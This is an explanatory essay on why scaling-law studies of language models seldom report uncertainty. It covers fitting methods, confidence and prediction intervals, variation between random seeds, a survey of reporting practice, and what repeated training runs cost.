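# Why published scaling-law studies rarely report uncertainty

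## What a scaling-law study measures, and the kinds of uncertainty it could report

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. For a language model, the loss is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), measured in nats per token; lower is better. Developers rely on these formulas because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. They train small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict a larger model's loss. Most published studies report the fitted numbers and a plot, but not how far the prediction could be wrong.

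### One study from start to finish

The most widely used formula comes from a DeepMind team. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The fit estimates the other five values. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and should correspond to the unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the training data is finite. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

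Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data from the DeepMind study and got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give a size penalty of about 0.081 and a data penalty of about 0.075. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.97, nearly all of which is E.

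A study begins with a grid of model sizes and token counts. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most studies are much smaller. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that the number of data points behind a fit, where reported, ranged from 4 to several hundred and was usually below 50. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), because each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

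In the simplest design, each run yields one number, its final loss. The team then searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the curve closest to all the losses. A run's residual is the gap between its measured loss and the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues used a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones, to limit the influence of a few odd runs on the curve. They also started the search from many different points, since a single search can end at a poor fit.

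The last step is extrapolation. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, the formula's loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best model size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If the two exponents are nearly equal, a is close to one half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The DeepMind team used this reasoning to conclude that Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much data. The team then trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, with the same budget, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

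### Why the curve looks like a straight line

A term such as A/N^α is a power law. If data are plentiful enough to ignore the last term of the formula, taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α log N

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The straightness belongs to the excess over the floor, as Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, set out; the loss itself bends as it nears E.

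*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI study, fitted the loss as L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. It included no floor on the loss and reported the exponent without an interval. Under this fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.85. Using ten times the parameters multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000, times the parameters. With an exponent of 0.070, it would take about 20,000 times, so a difference in the third decimal place matters.

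### Four kinds of uncertainty in one small data set

Suppose a team trains five models, all with ample data, and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. The numbers are invented.

| Parameters | Measured loss | Fitted loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.34 | 3.33 | +0.01 |
| 30 million | 3.06 | 3.06 | 0.00 |
| 100 million | 2.77 | 2.79 | −0.02 |
| 300 million | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0.00 |
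| 1 billion | 2.35 | 2.34 | +0.01 |

The fitted exponent is 0.076, and the line gives a predicted loss of 1.65 for a model with 100 billion parameters. The team could report at least four kinds of uncertainty in these numbers.

One is the spread between replicate runs, which repeat the training with the same settings but a different seed. The seed is a number that determines the random initial weights and the order of the data. Say the team trains the 100-million-parameter model four more times and gets 2.78, 2.77, 2.76 and 2.77. With the original run included, the standard deviation is 0.007. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a similar standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model, and nearly as much when only the initial weights or only the data order changed. This spread measures how much a single run's result varies by chance at one model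 size, but it does not give the team a range for the exponent.

That requires a parameter interval, which is a range of values for a fitted number that the data support at a stated confidence level. The residuals are enough to compute one. Their typical size is s, the square root of the sum of squared residuals (in logarithms) divided by n − 2, where n is the number of runs. Dividing s by √Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the logarithm of model size and x̄ is its average, gives the standard error of the slope. In the example, the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.072 to 0.081. Alternatively, the bootstrap refits the curve to many random resamples of the runs, drawn with replacement, and takes the standard deviation of each refitted number as its standard error.

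A prediction interval is a range in which the result of a new run should fall with a stated probability. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on fitting straight lines, gives its half-width as

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x_h − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²)

where x_h is the point of the forecast and t a multiplier that depends on the confidence level and the number of runs (3.18 for five runs at 95%). The 1 under the root stands for the new run's own scatter. The remaining terms stand for doubt about where the line lies, which grows with distance from the data. For another model of 100 million parameters the interval is 2.74 to 2.84, although the line itself is known there to within 2.77 to 2.81. At 100 billion parameters the prediction interval is 1.59 to 1.71, about twice as wide in relative terms.

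The two intervals also respond differently to more data. With 500 runs at the same five sizes and the same scatter, the half-width for the exponent would shrink from about 0.005 to 0.0003. The prediction interval at 100 billion parameters would narrow only from ±0.06 to ±0.02, because a new run would still have the same scatter. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* also found that the width of its prediction intervals for benchmark scores came mainly from variation in the scores themselves, and less from estimation error. Far from the data, estimation error can contribute more than scatter. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) made independent fits, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, largely because each sample gave a different value for the floor.

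Penn State's formula should be used only when the new point lies within the range of the data. Scaling-law studies deliberately forecast beyond that range, so a 95% prediction interval is valid only if the line stays straight all the way to the larger model.

The forecast also depends on analysis choices. If a second analyst takes the same five losses but assumes a floor of E = 1 and fits the straight line to L − 1, the forecast for 100 billion parameters becomes 1.78. The exponent becomes 0.119, which is not directly comparable with 0.076 because it describes the excess over the floor. Both curves pass within 0.03 of every measured loss, but 1.78 lies well outside the interval of 1.59 to 1.71 because that interval was calculated assuming a line without a floor.

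Many other choices can have this effect. Li and colleagues refitted several data sets, varying one decision at a time, and every decision they varied changed the result. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 at large budgets; when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Error bars occasionally reflect such a choice. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* describes one of its uncertainties as a result of the fitting window rather than a purely statistical error.

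*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), a report from a European open-model project, gives enough data to compare the different kinds of uncertainty within one study. Across five seeds, the loss of a 50-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0027. For the Hoffmann formula, the bootstrap standard errors of A and B were larger than the estimates themselves. A was 209 with a standard error of 210, and B was 529 with a standard error of 1,300. The fitted curve missed the losses of larger, 1.7-billion-parameter models, which were held out of the fit, by a typical 0.017. A different formula, with an extra exponent that ties model size and data together, cut that error to 0.006. It also moved α from 0.28 to 0.49, a change about four times the original estimate's bootstrap standard error of 0.05.

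It may seem odd that A can be almost unknown while the forecast is good. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out an extreme case. If every run uses the same number k of tokens per parameter, and α equals β, the formula collapses to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs can then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, because a lower B can offset a higher A. This doesn't affect forecasts at the same ratio k, but forecasts at other ratios depend on the split between A and B, so the wide interval on A is a sign that they may be unreliable.

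### Which of these need new training runs

Each replicate is a new training run, so repeating every run in a study five times takes five times as much training compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five model sizes, which required 45 new training runs, and the largest of those models had only 410 million parameters.

The expense of training may explain why a study has no replicates, but it cannot explain why a fitted exponent has no interval, because a parameter interval needs only the runs that the team has already made. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated standard errors without training a model or having the original loss values. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, refitted the curve to 4,000 resamples and obtained a standard error of about 0.02 for each exponent. The same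 residuals can also be used to calculate a prediction interval under a chosen formula or to compare two formulas. Testing the effect of training choices, such as the learning rate, does require new runs unless the team has already varied them.

The calculation from residuals cannot separate variation between seeds from the other reasons a run might miss the curve. That requires replicates. In the invented data, the 100-million-parameter run sits 0.02 below the line, about three times the standard deviation between seeds, and its replicates fall in the same place, so chance is a poor explanation. The learning rate may have suited that size unusually well, or the true curve may not be straight. From the five original losses alone, the team could not have known that there was anything to investigate.

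## How often uncertainty is reported

Li and colleagues' survey of 51 scaling papers is the main evidence on reporting practice. To assess whether a reader could reproduce each study, they recorded details such as the training set-up and the curve-fitting method. They did not count how many papers repeat runs with different seeds or give intervals, though they name a few that give intervals. Their counts also show how often readers have the data to calculate their own intervals.

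### What the survey counted

| What the paper provides | Papers | Share of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 | 88% |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 | 78% |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 | 71% |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 | 57% |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 | 55% |
| Analysis code | 19 | 37% |
| Scores or trained models | 17 | 33% |

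Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose the papers. Most of the 51 are about language models, and the rest cover areas such as vision, speech and recommendation systems. The percentages describe these papers and are only a rough guide to the field.

The total number of papers also differs, with 42 in the text and 51 in the table. The text says that 19 of 42 papers have analysis code. It also calls the 23 papers that do not describe their fitting "a little over half", which is true of 42 papers but not of 51. Li and colleagues may have added nine papers to the survey after writing that passage. The conference version has the same mismatch. The appendix covers all 51 papers individually, which supports the table.

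The appendix contradicts the text's statement that most papers that give a number fit their curves to fewer than 50 data points. The statement is true of training runs, since about 30 papers list fewer than 50 runs per fitted law, but at most 13 of the 29 papers that give a number of data points have fewer than 50. The two counts differ because many teams measure the loss several times during each run. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, had up to 1,500 points from at most 450 runs. Measurements from the same run share a seed and settings, so they give much less information about uncertainty than the same number of separate runs.

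The appendix has no column for seeds or intervals. Seeds appear once, in a note that a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues took the median result over several runs with different seeds. The most closely related column records whether a paper validated its scaling law. It has 25 "yes" entries, 10 "no" and 11 "not specified", and the question does not apply to the other five. A "yes" usually means that the team extended its curve to a larger model and checked that the measured loss fell close to it, which does not require calculating an interval.

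Li and colleagues name only four papers that used confidence intervals and goodness-of-fit measures. Two are *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) and *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). The other two are machine translation studies by Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) and Bansal and colleagues (2022). Li and colleagues are inconsistent about the Bansal paper, which their appendix marks as not validated.

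The list is also incomplete, because at least three more of the 51 papers report some measure of spread. Besiroglu and colleagues gave standard errors for their refit of the DeepMind data, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave ranges for the exponents of the best model size and token count. Ivgi and colleagues, in a 2022 study, bootstrapped fits to between five and eight points. According to the survey, they dropped outlying solutions and kept those between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which is a 95% bootstrap interval. If all four papers on the list count, the total is seven of the 45 papers with a fitted law, or about one in six. The true number could be higher, because Li and colleagues did not search for intervals systematically.

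The newest papers in the survey date from 2024. Some later studies report uncertainty, such as the 2026 OpenEuroLLM report, which includes bootstrap standard errors. But a few examples are not enough to tell whether the share of studies that do so has risen.

### The exponents in Kaplan et al. (2020)

The OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues, which made scaling laws prominent in language modelling, gives no uncertainty interval for any exponent. It does estimate several exponents more than once, from different runs or by different methods, so readers can see how much the values vary.

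| Exponent | Fitted directly | Other values in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against parameters | 0.076 | 0.076 and 0.077 in joint fits |
| Loss against training data | 0.095 | 0.103 in a joint fit |
| Loss against compute, spent optimally | 0.050 | 0.052 and 0.054, calculated from other exponents |
| Best model size against compute | 0.73 | 0.71, calculated from other exponents |

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent for data in two ways. They got 0.095 by training a single 36-layer model on subsets of their text, and 0.103, about 8% higher, by fitting one formula to models and data sets of many sizes. The exponent for parameters hardly changed in the joint fit. They describe the joint fit's values as very slightly different and attribute the change to fitting the full formula. That may be right, but chance could also have contributed, and a reader cannot judge how much without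 intervals on the two estimates.

The choice between the two values affects the paper's advice on how much data to use. To avoid overfitting, the data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the ratio of the two exponents. Kaplan and colleagues give this ratio as 0.74 and present it as following from the directly fitted values. But those values give 0.076/0.095, which is 0.80, while 0.74 comes from 0.076/0.103. For a model eight times larger, both ratios give roughly five times the data. For a model a thousand times larger, 0.74 gives about 170 times the data and 0.80 gives about 250 times.

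Kaplan and colleagues come closest to a statistical statement when they discuss how long to train a model. They find that the best number of training steps grows as compute to the power 0.03, and add that their results "may even be consistent with an exponent of zero". They give no uncertainty range for the exponent, so readers can't check whether it includes zero.

Compute is proportional to model size times batch size (in tokens) times the number of steps, so the three exponents must sum to 1. With 0.73 for model size and 0.24 for batch size, 0.03 is left for the number of steps. An error of 0.03 in either of the larger exponents would be enough to bring this to zero, and the paper's two values for model size already differ by 0.02. A separate formula in the paper, based on the shape of the learning curves, gives about 0.07 when calculated from the printed values. Kaplan and colleagues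 write that this formula closely matches their measurements.

The missing interval matters little here. If compute grows a millionfold, the number of steps grows by a factor of 1.5 with an exponent of 0.03 and by a factor of 2.6 with an exponent of 0.07. In both cases, nearly all of the extra compute should go into larger models and batches, as the paper recommends.

Uncertainty matters more for a forecast near the end of "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends must eventually contradict each other. One predicts the loss from compute, and the other sets a lower limit on the loss from the amount of data, which grows slowly in their recommended training. The trends cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), for a model with about a trillion parameters. The scaling laws must fail by that point,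 and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that it may mark the best performance Transformer language models can reach.

Here Kaplan and colleagues do quantify their uncertainty, calling the values "highly uncertain" and saying that they could move by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. Even that range may be too narrow. With the directly fitted data exponent and the paper's other summary values, the lines cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days. Replacing only the data trend with the one from the joint fit moves the crossing to about 260,000 petaflop/s-days. The two lines have similar slopes, so a small change in either moves the crossing a long way.

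In a section on caveats, Kaplan and colleagues warn that, without a theory, it is difficult to know when the scaling laws can be trusted. They also estimated how much the loss varies between random seeds, but did not use that estimate to calculate intervals for the exponents.

### What the exceptions printed

Porian and colleagues show what intervals add. They investigated why Kaplan and colleagues had found much faster growth in the best model size with compute than Hoffmann and colleagues later did. They reproduced the main features of the Kaplan set-up on two text collections, then changed one aspect at a time and refitted the exponent. The table gives each exponent with its 95% interval.

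| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan et al. | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) |
| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) |

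The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. It rises during the warm-up at the start of a run and usually decays afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the treatment of the learning rate explained the disagreement.

The intervals help a reader judge each step. Counting the output layer lowers the exponent by far more than the width of any interval, so the kind of noise the team modelled cannot explain the change. Matching the decay to the length of the run lowers it by only about 0.03. On OpenWebText2, the intervals before and after this change mostly overlap, so these runs give little evidence that decay mattered. The final intervals include 0.5, the value from Hoffmann and colleagues. The same table lists the original exponents from both older studies without intervals.

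To calculate the intervals, Porian and colleagues trained some of their smaller models with seven seeds each and measured how much the loss varied. They then added random noise of that size to the measured losses and found the best model size for each compute budget. They repeated this many times, fitted a power law to each set of results and took the interval from the spread of the exponents. These intervals account for noise in the losses, but not for the possibility that the power law is the wrong curve.

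They also reported an interval for the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget, which is about 23,000 times the largest budget in their fits.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge fitted parameters by how well they predict results at larger scales. In their main example, they trained an image model on increasing amounts of data and measured its error rate on a classification task. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the results from up to 500 million training examples. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a different floor could make up for a different exponent.

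The best-fit exponent was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples. Halving the error above the floor takes about 18 times as much data at −0.24 and about six times as much at −0.40. A paper that reported only the best fit would have overestimated the data needed by a factor of about three, and readers could not have detected this from the plot. This example covers one model and one task, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

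### Why readers cannot calculate the missing intervals

A reader could calculate the interval that a paper leaves out from the size, training data and loss of each run, but not from the fitted exponent alone. In the worked example, the five invented models gave an exponent of 0.076 with a 95% interval of 0.072 to 0.081. If every residual (in logarithms) were five times as large, the fitted line would be the same and the exponent would still be 0.076, but the interval would run from 0.053 to 0.100.

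Most papers do not release their run data. Of the 17 papers in the survey that released scores or trained models, 14 released the scores, according to the appendix. The other three released only models, so a reader would have to evaluate each one before refitting the curve. Publishing only the analysis code lets a reader check the method but not repeat the calculation. Li and colleagues list the translation study by Ghorbani and colleagues as having published its code but neither scores nor models.

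According to the survey, two of the most influential studies, by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, released no training code, analysis code, models or scores. The survey's entries are the same for the reports on Gopher, PaLM 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek LLM, all large models from major developers. When Li and colleagues tried to fit the Kaplan formula to other data, they got an absurd result, which they suspect is partly due to unreported details of the original procedure.

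The survey may slightly understate how much data is available. It lists no released models for Porian and colleagues, who published theirs along with their data and code. It also lists no released scores for the Bansal paper, although Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point readers to that paper for their translation data. These two errors would not change the survey's overall findings.

When a study's data is unavailable, a reader can try to recover it from a published figure, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the DeepMind study. That worked because the figure was in a vector format, which stores exact shapes instead of pixels, and showed the size, compute and loss of each run. The method fails if a figure shows only a fitted line or leaves out some of the runs. It can also introduce errors, as Li and colleagues warn about the recovered data.

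When run data is public, other researchers can refit the scaling laws under different assumptions and calculate their own intervals. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses and test results from 485 previously published models, and released the data. Outsiders cannot do the same for the small models that a company trains to plan a large one and then keeps private.

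## Whether repeated training runs cost too much and vary too little to matter

Even public run data cannot show how much results vary between seeds if a team trained each model only once. Researchers who do this often cite limited compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs "due to compute constraints". *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a comparison of optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training), calls repeats with several seeds "computationally impractical". Other researchers assume that a second run would give almost the same result. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, call this the conventional wisdom about image generators.

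### What repeats would cost

Measuring seed noise takes new training runs, but a study does not have to repeat all of its runs, and small runs cost far less than large ones. The objection that repeated runs cost too much assumes that a study must repeat every run, and few teams could triple their compute to do that.

The DeepMind study shows how unevenly compute is spread across training runs. For one of their estimates, Hoffmann and colleagues set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. The table assumes the same number of runs at every budget.

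| Budget (10^18 FLOP) | Share of the study's compute | Compute added by two extra repeats of everything up to this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 8% |
| 300 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 600 | 12% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 59% | 200% |

The top budget uses 59% of the compute, and the lowest six use 10% in total. Repeating every run in those six twice more would therefore add about 20% to the total compute. Those runs include sizable models. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of the six budgets is enough to train a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, compared with about 5 billion for the top budget.

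The result assumes that the team trained the same number of models at every budget. If the team trained twice as many models at each of the six lower budgets as at each of the top three, the lower six would take 18% of the compute, and the repeats would add 36%, which is still far less than 200%.

For a developer, the more relevant comparison is with the large run that the small ones help to plan. If there were ten models at each budget, the whole grid would use 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 9% of the 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla. Two extra repeats of the lowest six budgets would use less than 2% of Chinchilla's compute. A team that only wanted to estimate seed noise could train the models in the lowest budget ten times each instead of once, which would add about 1% to the grid's compute. The compute required is therefore a good reason for single runs at the largest budgets, but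 not across the whole grid.

Several groups have used more compute than this on repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten 410-million-parameter models on about 300 billion tokens each. Each run took roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP, more than the seventh budget in the table. They stopped at that size because their compute was limited. They also mention a 2024 study by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens each. Each of those runs took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly three times DeepMind's top budget, so repeats at that scale are expensive but possible.

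The largest public set of repeated runs comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The work took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. The team ran all three seeds to the end only for the 1-billion-parameter models, and stopped the second and third runs at smaller sizes after 25% of the compute.

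A tight compute budget would suggest the opposite, since a 1-billion-parameter run in this set used about 44 times as much compute as a 150-million-parameter run. But the team was testing how well small experiments predict which text collection is best for a larger model. They wanted a reliable answer at the large size, and full repeats at the small sizes would have used some of the compute that small experiments are meant to save. Because fitting a scaling law required finished runs, this choice left each of the eight scaling-law methods with one attempt, using one seed, while the simpler method of ranking the collections at a single size got three.

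For *Signal and Noise* (2025), another team at the institute, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, trained 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They still describe seed noise as too expensive to measure in large models.

Researchers can routinely repeat training runs when the models are small. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) averages the loss over five seeds before estimating how long to train each size of model. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) studies models that predict how often motor insurance customers make a claim. Richman trained each model five times, averaged the predictions, and fitted the scaling laws to the loss of the averaged predictions, counting the compute of all five runs. Averaging reduces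 seed noise, but the fitted curve then describes the combined predictions of five models, which are usually better than those of a single model. Readers need the five separate losses to see how much the runs varied.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* calls training every model several times "wasteful" and recommends using the compute to train models of additional sizes, each with its own seed. This is good advice for estimating an exponent, because a new size improves the estimate as a repeat would and also tests the shape of the curve. However, if every run has a different size, the team cannot tell seed noise from a fault in the formula. A few repeats at one or two small sizes are enough to separate them, and they leave most of the compute for new sizes.

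*Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) estimates how the best learning rate changes with the amount of training data. The study reran one 350-million-parameter model with two more seeds at each of three learning rates, six extra runs in total, and found that the estimated best learning rate varied by about 3%.

A paper can mention many seeds without repeating any training. Kricheli and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and token count, always with seed 42. The 30 seeds they list for one part of their analysis only set the starting points of the curve fitting.

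### Whether small models show how noisy large ones are

A defender of single runs could reply that cheap repeats of a small model are a poor guide to a large one, because results may vary by a different amount at 200 million parameters than at 5 billion. The evidence on this is mixed.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. Their predictions first converge and then diverge. Late in training, the predictions of larger models converge again, but those of smaller models do not. This suggests that measuring noise in small models would overestimate it in large ones. But two models can disagree about many individual tokens and still have the same average loss, so the finding may not apply to the losses in a scaling-law fit.

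The runs by van der Wal and colleagues suggest otherwise. None of their 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier in final accuracy, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters were, and in both the loss had spiked during training. Repeating only the smaller runs would not have revealed this. Ten runs are too few to show how common such failures are, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from 3% to 56%.

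The most detailed evidence comes from Dufour and colleagues, who trained image generators of four sizes, with about 20 to 25 seeds at each size. They scored the models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones; lower is better. The standard deviation between seeds stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score at every size and stage of training they checked. At the end of training, it was 0.74% for the smallest model, 1.24% and 1.72% for the next two, and 1.42% for the largest. A team that measured the noise only in the smallest model would have underestimated the noise in the largest by about half, but even that rough estimate is much better than none. FID is not a loss, and the study covers one type of model and one set of images, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

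A scaling-law curve is fitted to small runs, so noise in those runs shifts the fitted numbers. Noise in large models matters more when a team compares its forecast with a single large run, or one large model with another.

For benchmark scores, Heineman and colleagues propose estimating the noise in a large model without a second run, by measuring how much a score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In their 1-billion-parameter models, the benchmarks that fluctuated most between late checkpoints also varied most between seeds (R² of 0.82 for different initial weights and 0.86 for different data orders). They then applied the method to the last 30 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model. The correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equal in size, and the comparison with repeated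 runs covers only one model size.

Porian and colleagues handled the problem for loss with a rule of thumb that sets the noise in their simulations according to each run's loss. They also estimated the error from measuring loss on a limited sample of text at 0.001 to 0.002. A team can reduce this error by testing on more text, without any more training.

### How much the loss varies between seeds

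The other defence is that seed noise is negligible. This holds only if the loss changes little between seeds and the differences a study reports are much larger than that change.

Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between seeds at "roughly 0.02". They do not say how many runs or which model sizes the figure comes from, or whether it is a standard deviation or a range. They used it as a threshold to work out how much data a model needs to keep the effect of overfitting smaller than the variation between seeds.

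It is unclear whether the 0.02 figure is in nats. The paper's formula for how much data to use depends on the relative increase in loss, and the published result, about 5,000 tokens multiplied by the parameter count to the power 0.74, follows from an increase of 2%. At a loss of 3 nats, that is an increase of 0.06 nats. Using 0.02 nats instead would have roughly tripled the data requirement.

Most later measurements of language models are smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Ghorbani and colleagues retrained translation models of eight sizes with four seeds each. The standard deviation of the loss averaged between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the test set, and the gap between the best and worst seed averaged between 0.005 and 0.015. These are close to the 0.0027 from Ajroldi and colleagues and the 0.008 from *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The model that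 produced the 0.008 had 300 million parameters but trained on only 200 million tokens, so it is not typical of a scaling-law study.

Some estimates are much larger. Bansal and colleagues found variation of up to 2% of the loss in another translation study, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022). *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* gives "up to 4%" in its introduction but later gives 3.5%, citing a 2021 study in which Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT. BERT is an older model that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so its noise may not be representative. The 2% and 4% figures are also maximums, and a maximum over many runs can be several times the standard deviation.

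Together, these studies suggest that two ordinary runs of the same language model usually differ by a few thousandths of a nat, and that an occasional run is much worse. The gap between 0.0027 and 4% probably comes more from differences in models, training and statistics than from a real disagreement.

Noise can also be large compared with the error of a fit. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fits a law to the error rates of image classifiers after pruning (removing some of their weights). On a small image data set, three repeats varied with a standard deviation of 3.4%, while the differences between the fitted law and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5.8%. Seed noise could therefore account for about a third of the variance in the law's errors (3.4² / 5.8² ≈ 0.34). Cost limited experiments on the larger ImageNet data set to one run each, so the same comparison isn't possible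 there.

### What the noise is worth in compute

A difference of 0.02 looks negligible next to a loss of 3. It looks larger as an amount of compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Suppose an unlucky run ends at 3.02 instead of 3.00. With the Kaplan exponent for compute, 0.05, the compute needed to make up the difference grows by a factor of

(3.02/3.00)^(1/0.05) = 1.14

or about 14%. If the figure from Kaplan and colleagues means 2% of the loss, the answer is 49%. A difference of 4%, the largest in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, is equivalent to a factor of 1.04^20, or 2.2.

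These conversions ignore the floor on the loss, or irreducible loss. The part of the loss above this floor shrinks faster with compute than the Kaplan exponent implies. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the floor is 1.817 and the rest is proportional to compute to the power −0.178.

| Difference in loss | No floor, loss of 3 | Floor of 1.817, loss of 3 | Floor of 1.817, loss of 1.97 |
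|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.14 times the compute | 1.10 times | 2.0 times |
| 4% | 2.2 times | 1.7 times | 10 times |

Including the floor makes the noise somewhat less important at a loss of 3, but far more important at 1.97, the fitted loss for Chinchilla, because only about 0.16 of that loss is above the floor. These figures are only illustrations, since the floor depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Noise in a model as large as Chinchilla may also be well below 0.02. Even so, noise that is a small percentage of the loss can be equivalent to a substantial difference in compute, especially for the best models.

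Dufour and colleagues measured the same effect without a formula. They took the unluckiest seed's final score and found when the luckiest seed had first reached it. The unluckiest seed needed 1.25 times as much training for the two smaller models and twice as much for the largest. They warn that researchers could claim a 1.3-fold speed-up because of a lucky seed alone. However, these measurements compare the extremes of about 20 runs, and two seeds picked at random would usually be much closer.

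### Which findings survive the noise

Seed noise could not plausibly create the appearance of a steady fall in loss over a very wide range of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a millionfold increase in compute cuts the loss in half, a drop more than ten times the largest seed effect in any of these studies.

The exact value of an exponent is more sensitive to this variation. Bansal and colleagues simulated scaling-law data in which each loss varied with a standard deviation of 2%, refitted the law many times and found that the exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.02. The test was pessimistic because 2% was the largest variation they had measured. The effect also depends on the range of model sizes. In the invented five-model example, where the largest model has 100 times the parameters of the smallest, noise of 2% would give the exponent of 0.076 a standard deviation of about 0.005.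 The noise between the invented replicates was only 0.25%, which would reduce that standard deviation to less than 0.001.

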